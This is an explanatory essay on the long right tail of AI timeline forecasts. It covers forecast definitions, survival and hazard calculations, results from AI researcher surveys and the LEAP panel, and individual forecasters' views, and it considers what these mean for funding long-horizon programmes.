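# The long right tail of AI timeline forecasts and its weight in cause prioritization

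## What a timeline distribution is and what lies in its right tail

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Forecasters usually quote a single year, most often the one by which they think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. The full forecast is a distribution that assigns probability to every possible arrival date and to the possibility that the event never happens. The distant dates form the right tail on a graph where time runs from left to right. Public debate tends to focus on near dates, such as whether AI will transform the world in two years or in ten, but even forecasters who expect a transformation within a few years usually assign some probability to dates after 2050.

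That probability matters to anyone who funds slow work. Suppose a foundation is considering a programme whose benefits begin in 2060. If AI has remade science, medicine and the economy by then, the programme may be useless or unnecessary, though it may still do some good in a world that nobody planned for. The foundation therefore needs to estimate the probability that AI will not have made such changes by 2060, which a forecast's headline year does not give.

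### Which event the forecast is about

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers pictured something much smaller, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had weakened the comparison. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

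This definition is based on AI's effects, which makes it relevant to planners but hard to check. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that nobody has specified what counts as a change "comparable to the industrial revolution". The philosopher Toby Ord offers some markers in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026): AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses a threshold of this size because plans that mature after it are likely to be seriously disrupted, a concern the foundation shares.

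Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability instead. It means, roughly, AI that matches or beats humans at most cognitive work, though each forecaster sets a different threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains.

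Surveys have used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for different levels of capability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a large survey of AI researchers, defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition concerns feasibility, so the machines need not have been adopted. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that gave one group of respondents the "every task" wording and another group a less demanding "human-level" version, under which machines need only beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

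These choices move forecast dates by decades. The newest AI Impacts survey asked about HLMI and about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could take over every occupation. The two events look nearly identical as defined, but the aggregate forecast reached 50% for HLMI in 2042 and for full automation only in 2098, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported.

Forecasters may also be predicting different stages of the same process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is deployed in common products, and when it measurably changes society. They point out that the productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first adoption. They doubt that AI would take as long, since software spreads almost instantly and capable systems might speed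 up their own deployment. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

For the foundation, the right tail of an AGI forecast is no substitute for the right tail of a transformative AI forecast. If deployment is slow, transformation will lag behind capability, and the AGI forecast will understate the chance that transformation comes late. A forecast for HLMI can also overstate that chance, because HLMI requires AI to be able to do every task. An AI that doubled the pace of science but couldn't do an electrician's job well would meet one of Ord's markers without qualifying as HLMI, perhaps for a long time.

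### How to read a distribution

Forecasters describe the same distribution in several ways, and it helps to know how to convert between them. The values in the table's right-hand column come from an invented forecast, made in 2026, with a median of 2035.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Density | How probable is arrival in this particular year? | 5% for 2035 |
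| Cumulative probability | How probable is arrival by this year? | 89% by 2050 |
| Survival probability S(t) | How probable is it that arrival has not happened by year t? | 11% for 2050 |
| Hazard rate | If it has not happened before this year, how probable is it this year? | 10% for 2035 |
| Median | By which year is arrival as likely as not? | 2035 |
| 80% interval | Which years remain after cutting off the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability? | 2029 to 2051 |

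The foundation wants to know S(t), the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by time t. It equals 100% minus the cumulative probability of arrival, so it can only fall or stay level over time. S(t) is called the survival function because it comes from the statistics of lifetimes, where it gives the chance that a patient is still alive or a machine part still works at time t.

The hazard rate is easy to confuse with the density. The density for 2035 is the chance, as seen from 2026, that AI arrives in that year, which is about 5% in the illustration. The hazard rate for 2035 is the chance that AI arrives in that year if it hasn't arrived earlier. The chance that it hasn't is 50%, so the hazard rate is 5% divided by 50%, or about 10%. Survival S at the start of next year equals S at the start of this year multiplied by one minus this year's hazard rate, so S falls from 50% at the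 start of 2035 to about 45% a year later.

Some forecasters begin with the hazard rate and derive everything else from it, as Tom Davidson did in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He started from Laplace's rule, an old formula for events that have never happened, which says that after n straight failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). According to Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, he found severe problems with applying the bare rule to AGI and replaced it with a wider family of updating rules, which led him to a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, given that AGI did not yet exist. Much has changed since then, but the method still helps explain long tails. Under Laplace's rule, each year of failure lowers the hazard for the next, and a falling hazard makes the tail long.

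### The three parts of the tail

Late arrival means that transformative AI comes after 2050 or never, and its probability is S(2050). This probability is worth splitting into arrival between 2050 and 2100, arrival after 2100, and no arrival.

The split matters because the foundation's programme fares differently in each. If transformative AI comes in 2070, a programme that begins to pay off in 2060 has ten undisturbed years. If it comes after 2100, the programme has at least forty, which for most purposes is its whole useful life. If it never comes, the disruption the foundation feared does not happen at all, though whatever prevented it might. A permanent technical obstacle or a lasting ban could leave the programme intact, whereas a collapse of civilisation would not. (Surveys can miss the last case by design: Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science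 continues without major negative disruption.)

The parts also differ in how well anyone can check them. If a forecaster gives 15% for arrival after 2050, we will know in 2050 whether the event has happened. Nobody can confirm "never" in any year, because the event could still happen later. As t grows, S(t) falls towards the probability of "never" and levels off there. A forecast that stops at 2100 combines this probability with that of arrival after 2100.

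### Why the distribution leans to the right

If transformative AI has not already arrived, it cannot arrive before today, but there is no latest possible date. A forecaster whose median is nine years away therefore puts half of her probability on the next nine years, while the other half can spread over centuries. If she thinks she could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the corresponding dates are three and twenty-seven years away, and the later date is three times as far from her median as the earlier one.

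Someone who felt sure that the date fell between 2033 and 2037 could hold a symmetrical distribution despite the boundary. The distribution skews right when the uncertainty is large compared with the expected wait, as it usually is. Ord's forecast in his Forethought essay has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years, so the early end is about nine years before the median and the late end is nearly ninety years after it. The peak of such a distribution is also a poor summary of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of short timelines, has his peak in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

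An average date is an even worse summary. To compute one, a forecaster multiplies each date by its probability and adds up the results, but "never" has no date. If she treats it as infinitely far off, even a one-in-a-thousand probability of "never" makes the average infinite. If she leaves it out, she is averaging only the cases in which AI arrives, which is a different forecast. She can still report a median if she gives "never" a probability below 50%, and the upper end of an 80% interval if she gives it less than 10%.

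### Two forecasts with the same median

Forecasts with the same median year can have very different tails. In another invented example, two forecasters in 2026 both give a median of 2035, a wait of nine years. Both use a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. They differ only in the standard deviation of that bell curve. The confident forecaster, whose forecast is the one in the table, sets it at 0.8, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.2. The unsure forecaster sets it at 1.4, which gives a factor of about 4.1.

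S(2050) depends on how far 2050 lies above the median. The natural logarithm of the 24-year wait until 2050 divided by the 9-year median wait is 0.98. Dividing that by each forecaster's spread puts 2050 at 1.23 standard deviations above the median for the confident forecaster and 0.70 for the unsure one. A bell curve has 11% and 24% of its area beyond those points, which are the two values of S(2050). The same steps for 2100, a wait of 74 years, give 0.4% and 7%. Two forecasters with the same median of 2035 therefore differ by a factor of two on the probability of arrival after 2050, and by a factor of about sixteen on arrival after 2100. Both forecasts also give "never" a probability of zero, whatever the forecasters believe about it, because the cumulative probability of every lognormal approaches 100% over time.

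The larger spread is close to that of a published forecast. The unsure forecaster's 80% interval runs from a wait of about 1.5 years to one of 54 years, a ratio of 36, compared with 33 for Ord's published interval. The confident forecaster's ratio is about 8.

The shape of the curve matters as well as its width. A third invented forecaster thinks the hazard is the same every year, about 7.4%. Her median is also 2035. She puts a 16% chance on AI arriving after 2050, which is more than the confident forecaster does, but only 0.3% on it arriving after 2100, which is slightly less. With a constant hazard, the remaining probability halves every nine years. Under a lognormal curve the hazard eventually declines, so the remaining probability shrinks more and more slowly. So even a median and a figure for 2050 together don't determine the far tail. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an outline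 of Ord's conversation with the interviewer Robert Wiblin, lists taking point estimates and discarding the error bars as a common mistake, and it is a serious one for work that takes a long time to produce results.

A long-horizon cause is a use of money or effort whose benefits come mostly ten or more years later. Ord's essay lists several activities that can qualify, including founding a research field, building a movement and doing foundational research. In 2009 he helped launch Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income. Seventeen years later, he counts more than 10,000 members, most of whom joined long after the founding work.

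How a wider spread affects a project depends on when the project pays off. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact and puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 1 in 5, so he expects 80% of the value he otherwise would. In the illustration, the chance that a five-year project finishes before transformative AI is 77% for the confident forecaster and 66% for the unsure one, whose wider curve puts more probability on very early dates as well as very late ones. The unsure forecaster's curve is more favourable to the foundation's programme, with a 17% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by 2060, compared with 5% for the confident forecaster.

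## What surveys, panels and forecasting platforms say about arrival after 2050

Few forecasters publish the probability that AI will arrive after 2050, so readers usually have to work it out. Forecasters stated some of the values below. Others are derived from stated values by arithmetic, sometimes with an assumed curve. Most of the forecasts concern HLMI or some version of AGI. Among the people who gave arrival dates, only Ord used a threshold based on AI's effects on the world.

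### AI researchers

Since 2016, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In the first round, with 352 respondents, the aggregate forecast reached a 50% probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 round, 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the newest, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the size of the newest sample but not the arrival dates, which come from Portfolio.

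The first of those changes mostly reflected the passage of time. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, but six years had passed, so the expected date moved only two years closer. A year later, it moved twelve years closer.

More than half of the probability for HLMI lay after 2050 in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, but less than half does in the newest round. The exact share depends on the spread. Grace and colleagues reported that the 2023 aggregate reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A lognormal curve through those two points has a spread of about 1.4, the same as the unsure forecaster's in the earlier illustration. If the newest answers have a similar spread around a median of 2042, about 40% of the probability lies after 2050. The same curve would put roughly 15% after 2100, but the table below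 omits this figure because it is extrapolated from answers about the near half of the distribution.

Even the 50% dates depend on analysts' judgement at two steps. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents give three pairs of year and probability, and analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

AI Impacts asked different respondents about full automation of labour, and says it is unclear why their answers were so much later. The 50% date of 2098 leaves just under half of the probability after 2100. For the same question in 2023, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. If the spread has stayed about the same, roughly three-quarters of the probability in the newest forecast falls after 2050. The same survey could therefore yield a figure of 40% or 75% for arrival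 after 2050, depending on the question used.

The second figure would have been even higher ten years ago. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in the 2016 round were a 10% chance of full automation within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. Someone who gave all three answers would have put more than 90% probability on dates after 2050 and more than half on dates after 2100.

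The same 2016 respondents also estimated how soon after HLMI technological progress would dramatically increase. Their median answers were a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within thirty. By these estimates, a transformation could easily come after 2050 even if HLMI arrived in 2042. The respondents had not seen current systems and might expect a shorter lag today.

Whether the sample is biased toward early or late dates is unclear, because it may be biased in both directions and neither effect has an estimated size. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. If those researchers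 expect earlier dates than academics do, the survey overstates late arrival. But Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the survey understate late arrival.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. This wave is more useful than most surveys for studying the tail because the institute asked separately whether AGI would arrive this century and when.

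Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then gave dates on the assumption that this would happen. The median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. (The superforecasters' median answers were similar, at 80% and 2047.)

The headline year of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. To include it, multiply the 80% by the half that falls after 2050, which gives 40%, and add the 20%. The result is a probability of about 60% for AGI after 2050 or never. The other quartiles convert in the same way:

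- 20% by 2039
- 40% by 2050
- 60% by 2065
- 80% by 2100.

The year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving therefore falls between 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation between those points gives about 2057, seven years after the headline figure.

This calculation is only approximate, because the median expert may not be the same person for both questions. In an invented panel of three, suppose the first panelist gives 90% for AGI this century and, if it comes, 80% for arrival by 2050. The second gives 80% and 20%, and the third gives 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in LEAP, so combining them gives 60% for late arrival. But the panelists' own probabilities of late arrival are 28%, 84% and 80%, with a median of 80%. Other combinations with the same two medians would produce a figure below 60%. Calculating LEAP's true median would require the individual answers.

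Medians can also hide a great deal of disagreement. In a 2025 survey by Murphy and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave only 30%.

LEAP's definition of AGI is also demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Since the system must meet this standard in every such occupation, the arrival date depends on the one that is hardest for AI. A footnote to the institute's report describes the threshold differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human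 performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher standard of performance but requires less breadth, and it gives no cost limit.

In the same wave, the institute asked a question closer to transformative AI, about how high AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by impact. Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Experts on average gave a 24% chance of Level 9 and 11% of Level 10, which leaves 65% for an effect smaller than agriculture's. The combined 35% for Levels 9 and 10 is well above the roughly 20% for AGI by 2039, though part of the gap may arise because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. The gap still suggests that many experts think AI could transform the world before it meets LEAP's definition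 of AGI. If so, the 60% figure overestimates the chance that transformative AI will arrive late.

The panel may also have underestimated near-term progress. METR, a research non-profit, measures AI progress by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a system can complete. The median expert expected the best system at the end of 2026 to complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On May 8, while the survey was still open and more than seven months of the year remained, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the best result at the end of the year is well above 3.4 hours, experts who assumed slower progress would have reason to move their longer-range forecasts earlier, though a forecast that looks only eight months ahead is weak evidence about 2070.

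### Forecasting platforms and quick polls

Users of Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, have changed their forecasts faster than any of the surveyed groups. In his essay for Forethought, Ord reproduces a graph in which their average expected wait for AGI fell over five years from about 50 years to about 5. He describes the community's full distribution as very broad, with a long right tail, but gives no percentiles.

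For example, if both forecasters had a median wait of five years from 2026, the confident one, with a spread of 0.8, would put about 2.5% of the probability after 2050, and the unsure one, with a spread of 1.4, would put about 13% there.

The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between October 1 and 9, 2026, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Only 3.9% thought that nobody could build it, while 22.3% thought it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. For superintelligence, which would considerably exceed the best human experts, 12.7% expected a wait of more than 25 years.

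These percentages are shares of respondents, so the 12.7% is not a probability of late superintelligence. A researcher who chose "three to five years" might still have given a 20% chance to dates after 2050, and the poll would not have recorded it. The sample is also small. The poll is useful because it was taken after the model releases of mid-2026. Even then, just over half of the respondents thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

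### Individual forecasters

Even Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance to arrival after 2050. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's median is 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Kokotajlo did not give a figure for 2100, but a lognormal curve through his median and that 10% point puts about 2% after that year. The curve seems to fit his forecast well, since it puts 24% after January 2037, the same share that Ord reads from Kokotajlo's own distribution.

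Ord's 80% interval for the wait until transformative AI ends at 100 years, so he places at least 10% of his probability after 2100. A lognormal distribution fitted to that endpoint and his median of 2038 gives about 14% after 2100 and about a third after 2050.

In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The probability that AGI has not arrived halves between 2034 and 2045. If it kept halving every eleven years, 18% would remain in 2050 and less than 1% in 2100. A lognormal distribution fitted to his 2034 and 2045 figures leaves 20% in 2050 and 4% in 2100. The choice of curve hardly affects the 2050 estimate but changes the 2100 estimate at least fourfold.

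Alexander explains why he gives late dates some probability, which forecasters seldom do. For dates somewhat later than his median, he cites possible obstacles: AI may stall near the top of the human range, it may need a kind of continuous learning that current workarounds can't provide, or computing power may run short around 2028. For dates after 2045, he has no particular mechanism in mind and is mostly allowing for error in his own picture of AI. He mentions the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", a general habit of expecting little to happen, and respect for smart people who think AI will develop like an ordinary technology.

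He also separates the existence of AGI from its use. He gives a 50% chance that AI will take at least ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. So if AGI appeared in 2041, there would be an even chance that AI was not yet doing half of knowledge work in 2051. Even so, transformation may not come late, because his median wait from AGI to AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is only four years.

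Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, represents longer timelines in Ord's essay. His median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, so even he puts less than half of his probability after 2050. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the least weight to late arrival of anyone Ord quotes. In early 2025 he said that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030".

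### The figures side by side

In the table, (s) marks a stated value and (d) a derived one. "Never" counts towards both of the last two columns.

| Source | When elicited | Sample | Threshold | Median | After 2050 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | HLMI | 2042 (s) | about 40% (d) | no reliable value |
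| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | Full automation of labour | 2098 (s) | about 75% (d) | just under 50% (d) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI, by agreement of most panelists | 2050 if before 2100 (s); about 2057 overall (d) | about 60% (d) | 20% (d) |
| Ord, in Forethought | 2026 | One person | Transformative AI | 2038 (s) | about 33% (d) | about 14% (d) |
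| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | By June 2026 | One person | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 (s) | 18% to 20% (d) | 1% to 4% (d) |
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | Before November 2026 | One person | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 (s) | about 10% (s) | about 2% (d) |
| Erdil, in Forethought | 2026 or earlier | One person | Full automation of remote work | 2045 (s) | under 50% (d) | no value |

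Differences in definition explain some of the range, but they can't explain the gap between Kokotajlo and LEAP, which reflects a disagreement about the pace of AI progress. Kokotajlo's threshold requires AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is about as demanding as LEAP's. LEAP adds conditions on cost, commercial availability and agreement among panelists, which could delay the date by some years but could hardly raise the chance of arrival after 2050 from 10% to 60%.

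The three individuals whose upper tails can be checked agree more about how wrong they might be. Measured from the median upwards, the spread is about 1.3 for Alexander, 1.4 for Kokotajlo and 1.7 for Ord. Each thinks the wait could plausibly be about four or five times the median. They differ mostly on the median, which is four years for Kokotajlo and twelve for Ord. Ord noticed the same pattern in 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which had similar shapes but covered different lengths of time.

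For the foundation whose programme begins to produce results in 2060, the chance that AI has not arrived by then is 7% on Kokotajlo's curve, 13% on Alexander's and 26% on Ord's. Interpolating between LEAP's quartiles gives about 47%. The individual forecasters are not a random sample, because Ord picked several of them to represent well-known positions. But the foundation can't dismiss the LEAP figure as the view of people who don't follow AI, or Kokotajlo's 10% as the view of someone inclined to expect delay.

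### What forecasters have said since mid-2026

The AI Impacts, LEAP and Alexander forecasts predate the model releases of July to September 2026. Ord's essay probably does too, since it refers to an article from "February". Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have published several revisions over the year, and each has moved their forecast dates earlier.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

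The large revision followed a METR report on November 5. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

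The summary of their revision gives no new probability for arrival after 2050. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave about 10% to arrival by some point in 2027 and 10% to arrival after 2050, so late dates made up about 11% of the probability remaining after 2027. If that share stayed the same and the chance of arrival before 2028 rose to between 35% and 65%, the probability of arrival after 2050 would fall to between 4% and 7%, a reduction of roughly a third to three-fifths.

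The true effect could be smaller, since Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement. Their forecast for 2027 excludes scenarios where this works. Some of those scenarios might belong in the tail, so a foundation needs a forecast that includes them.

Others who follow AI closely moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the METR report, saying it could help competitors.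 Outsiders therefore can't check how strong the case for the revision is.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that short-timeline forecasts rest on the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in those companies' own work. The length of real task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures, while METR's conclusion concerns only Anthropic. Progress may differ between the companies, or one of the measures may be misleading. Either way, four months of slower growth at OpenAI is much stronger evidence against arrival in 2027 than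 for arrival after 2050.

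## How question wording and curve fitting change the tail

The newest AI Impacts survey puts about 40% of the probability after 2050 if the question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and about 75% if it is about full automation of labour. Each respondent gave only three answers, and both figures come from curves fitted to those answers. To show how much of the tail comes from the respondents, the example below follows an invented researcher who takes the 2023 survey and gives the median answer to every question.

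### Tasks or occupations

The survey software randomly picks which milestone to ask a respondent about. If it picks HLMI, she reads the "every task" definition and the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, then gives her forecast.

A respondent who gets the full automation version starts by estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and by naming an occupation she expects to be among the last automated. She then gives dates for full automation. Both versions include instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

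An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, or only slightly later. But in every round, the aggregate forecast has put full automation more than fifty years after HLMI. The first three rows below come from Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from Portfolio. The ratios are derived.

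| Survey round | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation | Gap in years | Wait for full automation as a multiple of the wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

(AI Impacts first published the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and small corrections to the data moved it by a year.) The gap between the two dates has narrowed in years since 2022, but only because both dates have moved earlier. It has kept growing relative to the wait for HLMI.

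Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They suggest several possibilities, and some are more convincing than others.

Only the HLMI question rules out a disruption to science, so people answering about full automation may be allowing for one. That can't explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. In the 2023 results, the forecast probability of full automation reached 20% in 2051, when the probability of HLMI was already above 50%. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to think there is about a 60% chance that something will derail science before 2051.

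Respondents may also picture physical work when they think of occupations and mental work when they think of tasks. But the same survey asked when AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home, and the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 17 years, sooner than for HLMI. Manual work could explain the gap only if other trades are far harder to automate than an electrician's.

Some respondents may be predicting when machines will actually take over the jobs, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. This could plausibly add a few decades to their forecasts, but probably not seven decades.

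The remaining suggestion is that thinking through particular jobs changes people's expectations. A respondent who has just named an especially difficult occupation has a concrete obstacle in mind, while someone asked about "every task" may not. The occupations respondents named most often in 2023 were in computing and mathematics, which forecasters such as Kokotajlo now expect AI to take over early. If examples like these made full automation seem remote, the gap should be smaller in a survey taken today. AI Impacts could test this more directly by asking some respondents about particular jobs before asking about HLMI.

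Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same question and gives them equal weight. His combined forecast, which takes the median of the respondents' curves instead of the average, reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. He is only moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement. He does it mainly because readers rarely see both results. He found seven papers that cited a 2023 date for either milestone, and six of them gave only the date for HLMI, the question with the thinner tail.

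### Years or probabilities

The software also picks at random how to ask for her forecast. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, she names the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, she gives the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other milestones use 50 years for the last question. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

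The two framings produce different curves, which suggests that people don't have a settled forecast in mind. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The difference also appears for narrower milestones. When asked about 2043, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by then. When asked for the year with a 50% chance, only about 15% of respondents named 2043 or later.

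The median answers that Adamczewski lists for HLMI give a heavier tail when the question fixes years instead of probabilities. With fixed probabilities, a researcher giving the median answers says 5, 20 and 50 years, which leaves a 10% chance that HLMI comes after 2073. With fixed years, she says 10%, 30% and 50%, which leaves a 50% chance that it comes after 2063.

Nobody has established why this happens. One plausible reason is that asking for the 90% year pushes a respondent to name a date by which the matter is nearly settled. If she only has to give a probability for 2063, she doesn't have to say when the rest of her probability falls. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weight them equally. They point out that even the 34-year wait was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022, so the framing did not create the shift towards earlier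 dates.

### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. Two numbers pick out one member of the family: a shape k and a scale θ, which is in years. The probability density at a wait of t years is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). With the fixed-probabilities answers, the fit works like this:

1. Write the answers as three points: 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 90% at 50 years.
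2. Choose trial values of k and θ, and calculate the curve's cumulative probability at 5, 20 and 50 years.
3. Subtract each result from her answer, square the three differences and add them up.
4. Adjust k and θ until the total is as small as possible.

The curve fits these answers best when k is about 1.6 and θ is about 15.6 years. It then comes within half a percentage point of each answer. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers in the same way and averages the curves.

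Our researcher's answers happen to suit a gamma curve. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but that more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve matched two of the answers but was far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent put the 90% point at 150 years, but the fitted curve had reached 99.98% by then, which cut the chance of later dates from 10% to 0.02%.

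The squared differences cause this problem because they count a five-point error at 99% as no worse than one at 50%, even though five points can be most of the remaining probability near certainty. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three answers.

Neither change made much difference to the aggregate forecast. He suggests this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable. Respondents also disagreed so much that the exact shape of each person's curve probably had little effect on the average. In his combined analysis, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of automation by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

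### Beyond the last answer

After a respondent's last point, the curve depends on the family the analyst chose. For our researcher, that point is 2073 with fixed probabilities and 2063 with fixed years. A gamma distribution's hazard rate eventually settles near 1/θ, which is about 6% a year for her fixed-probabilities answers. The curve therefore assumes that a century of failure would not lower her estimate of the chance of success in the following year. A lognormal distribution's hazard rate eventually falls, and her answers don't show which assumption she would accept.

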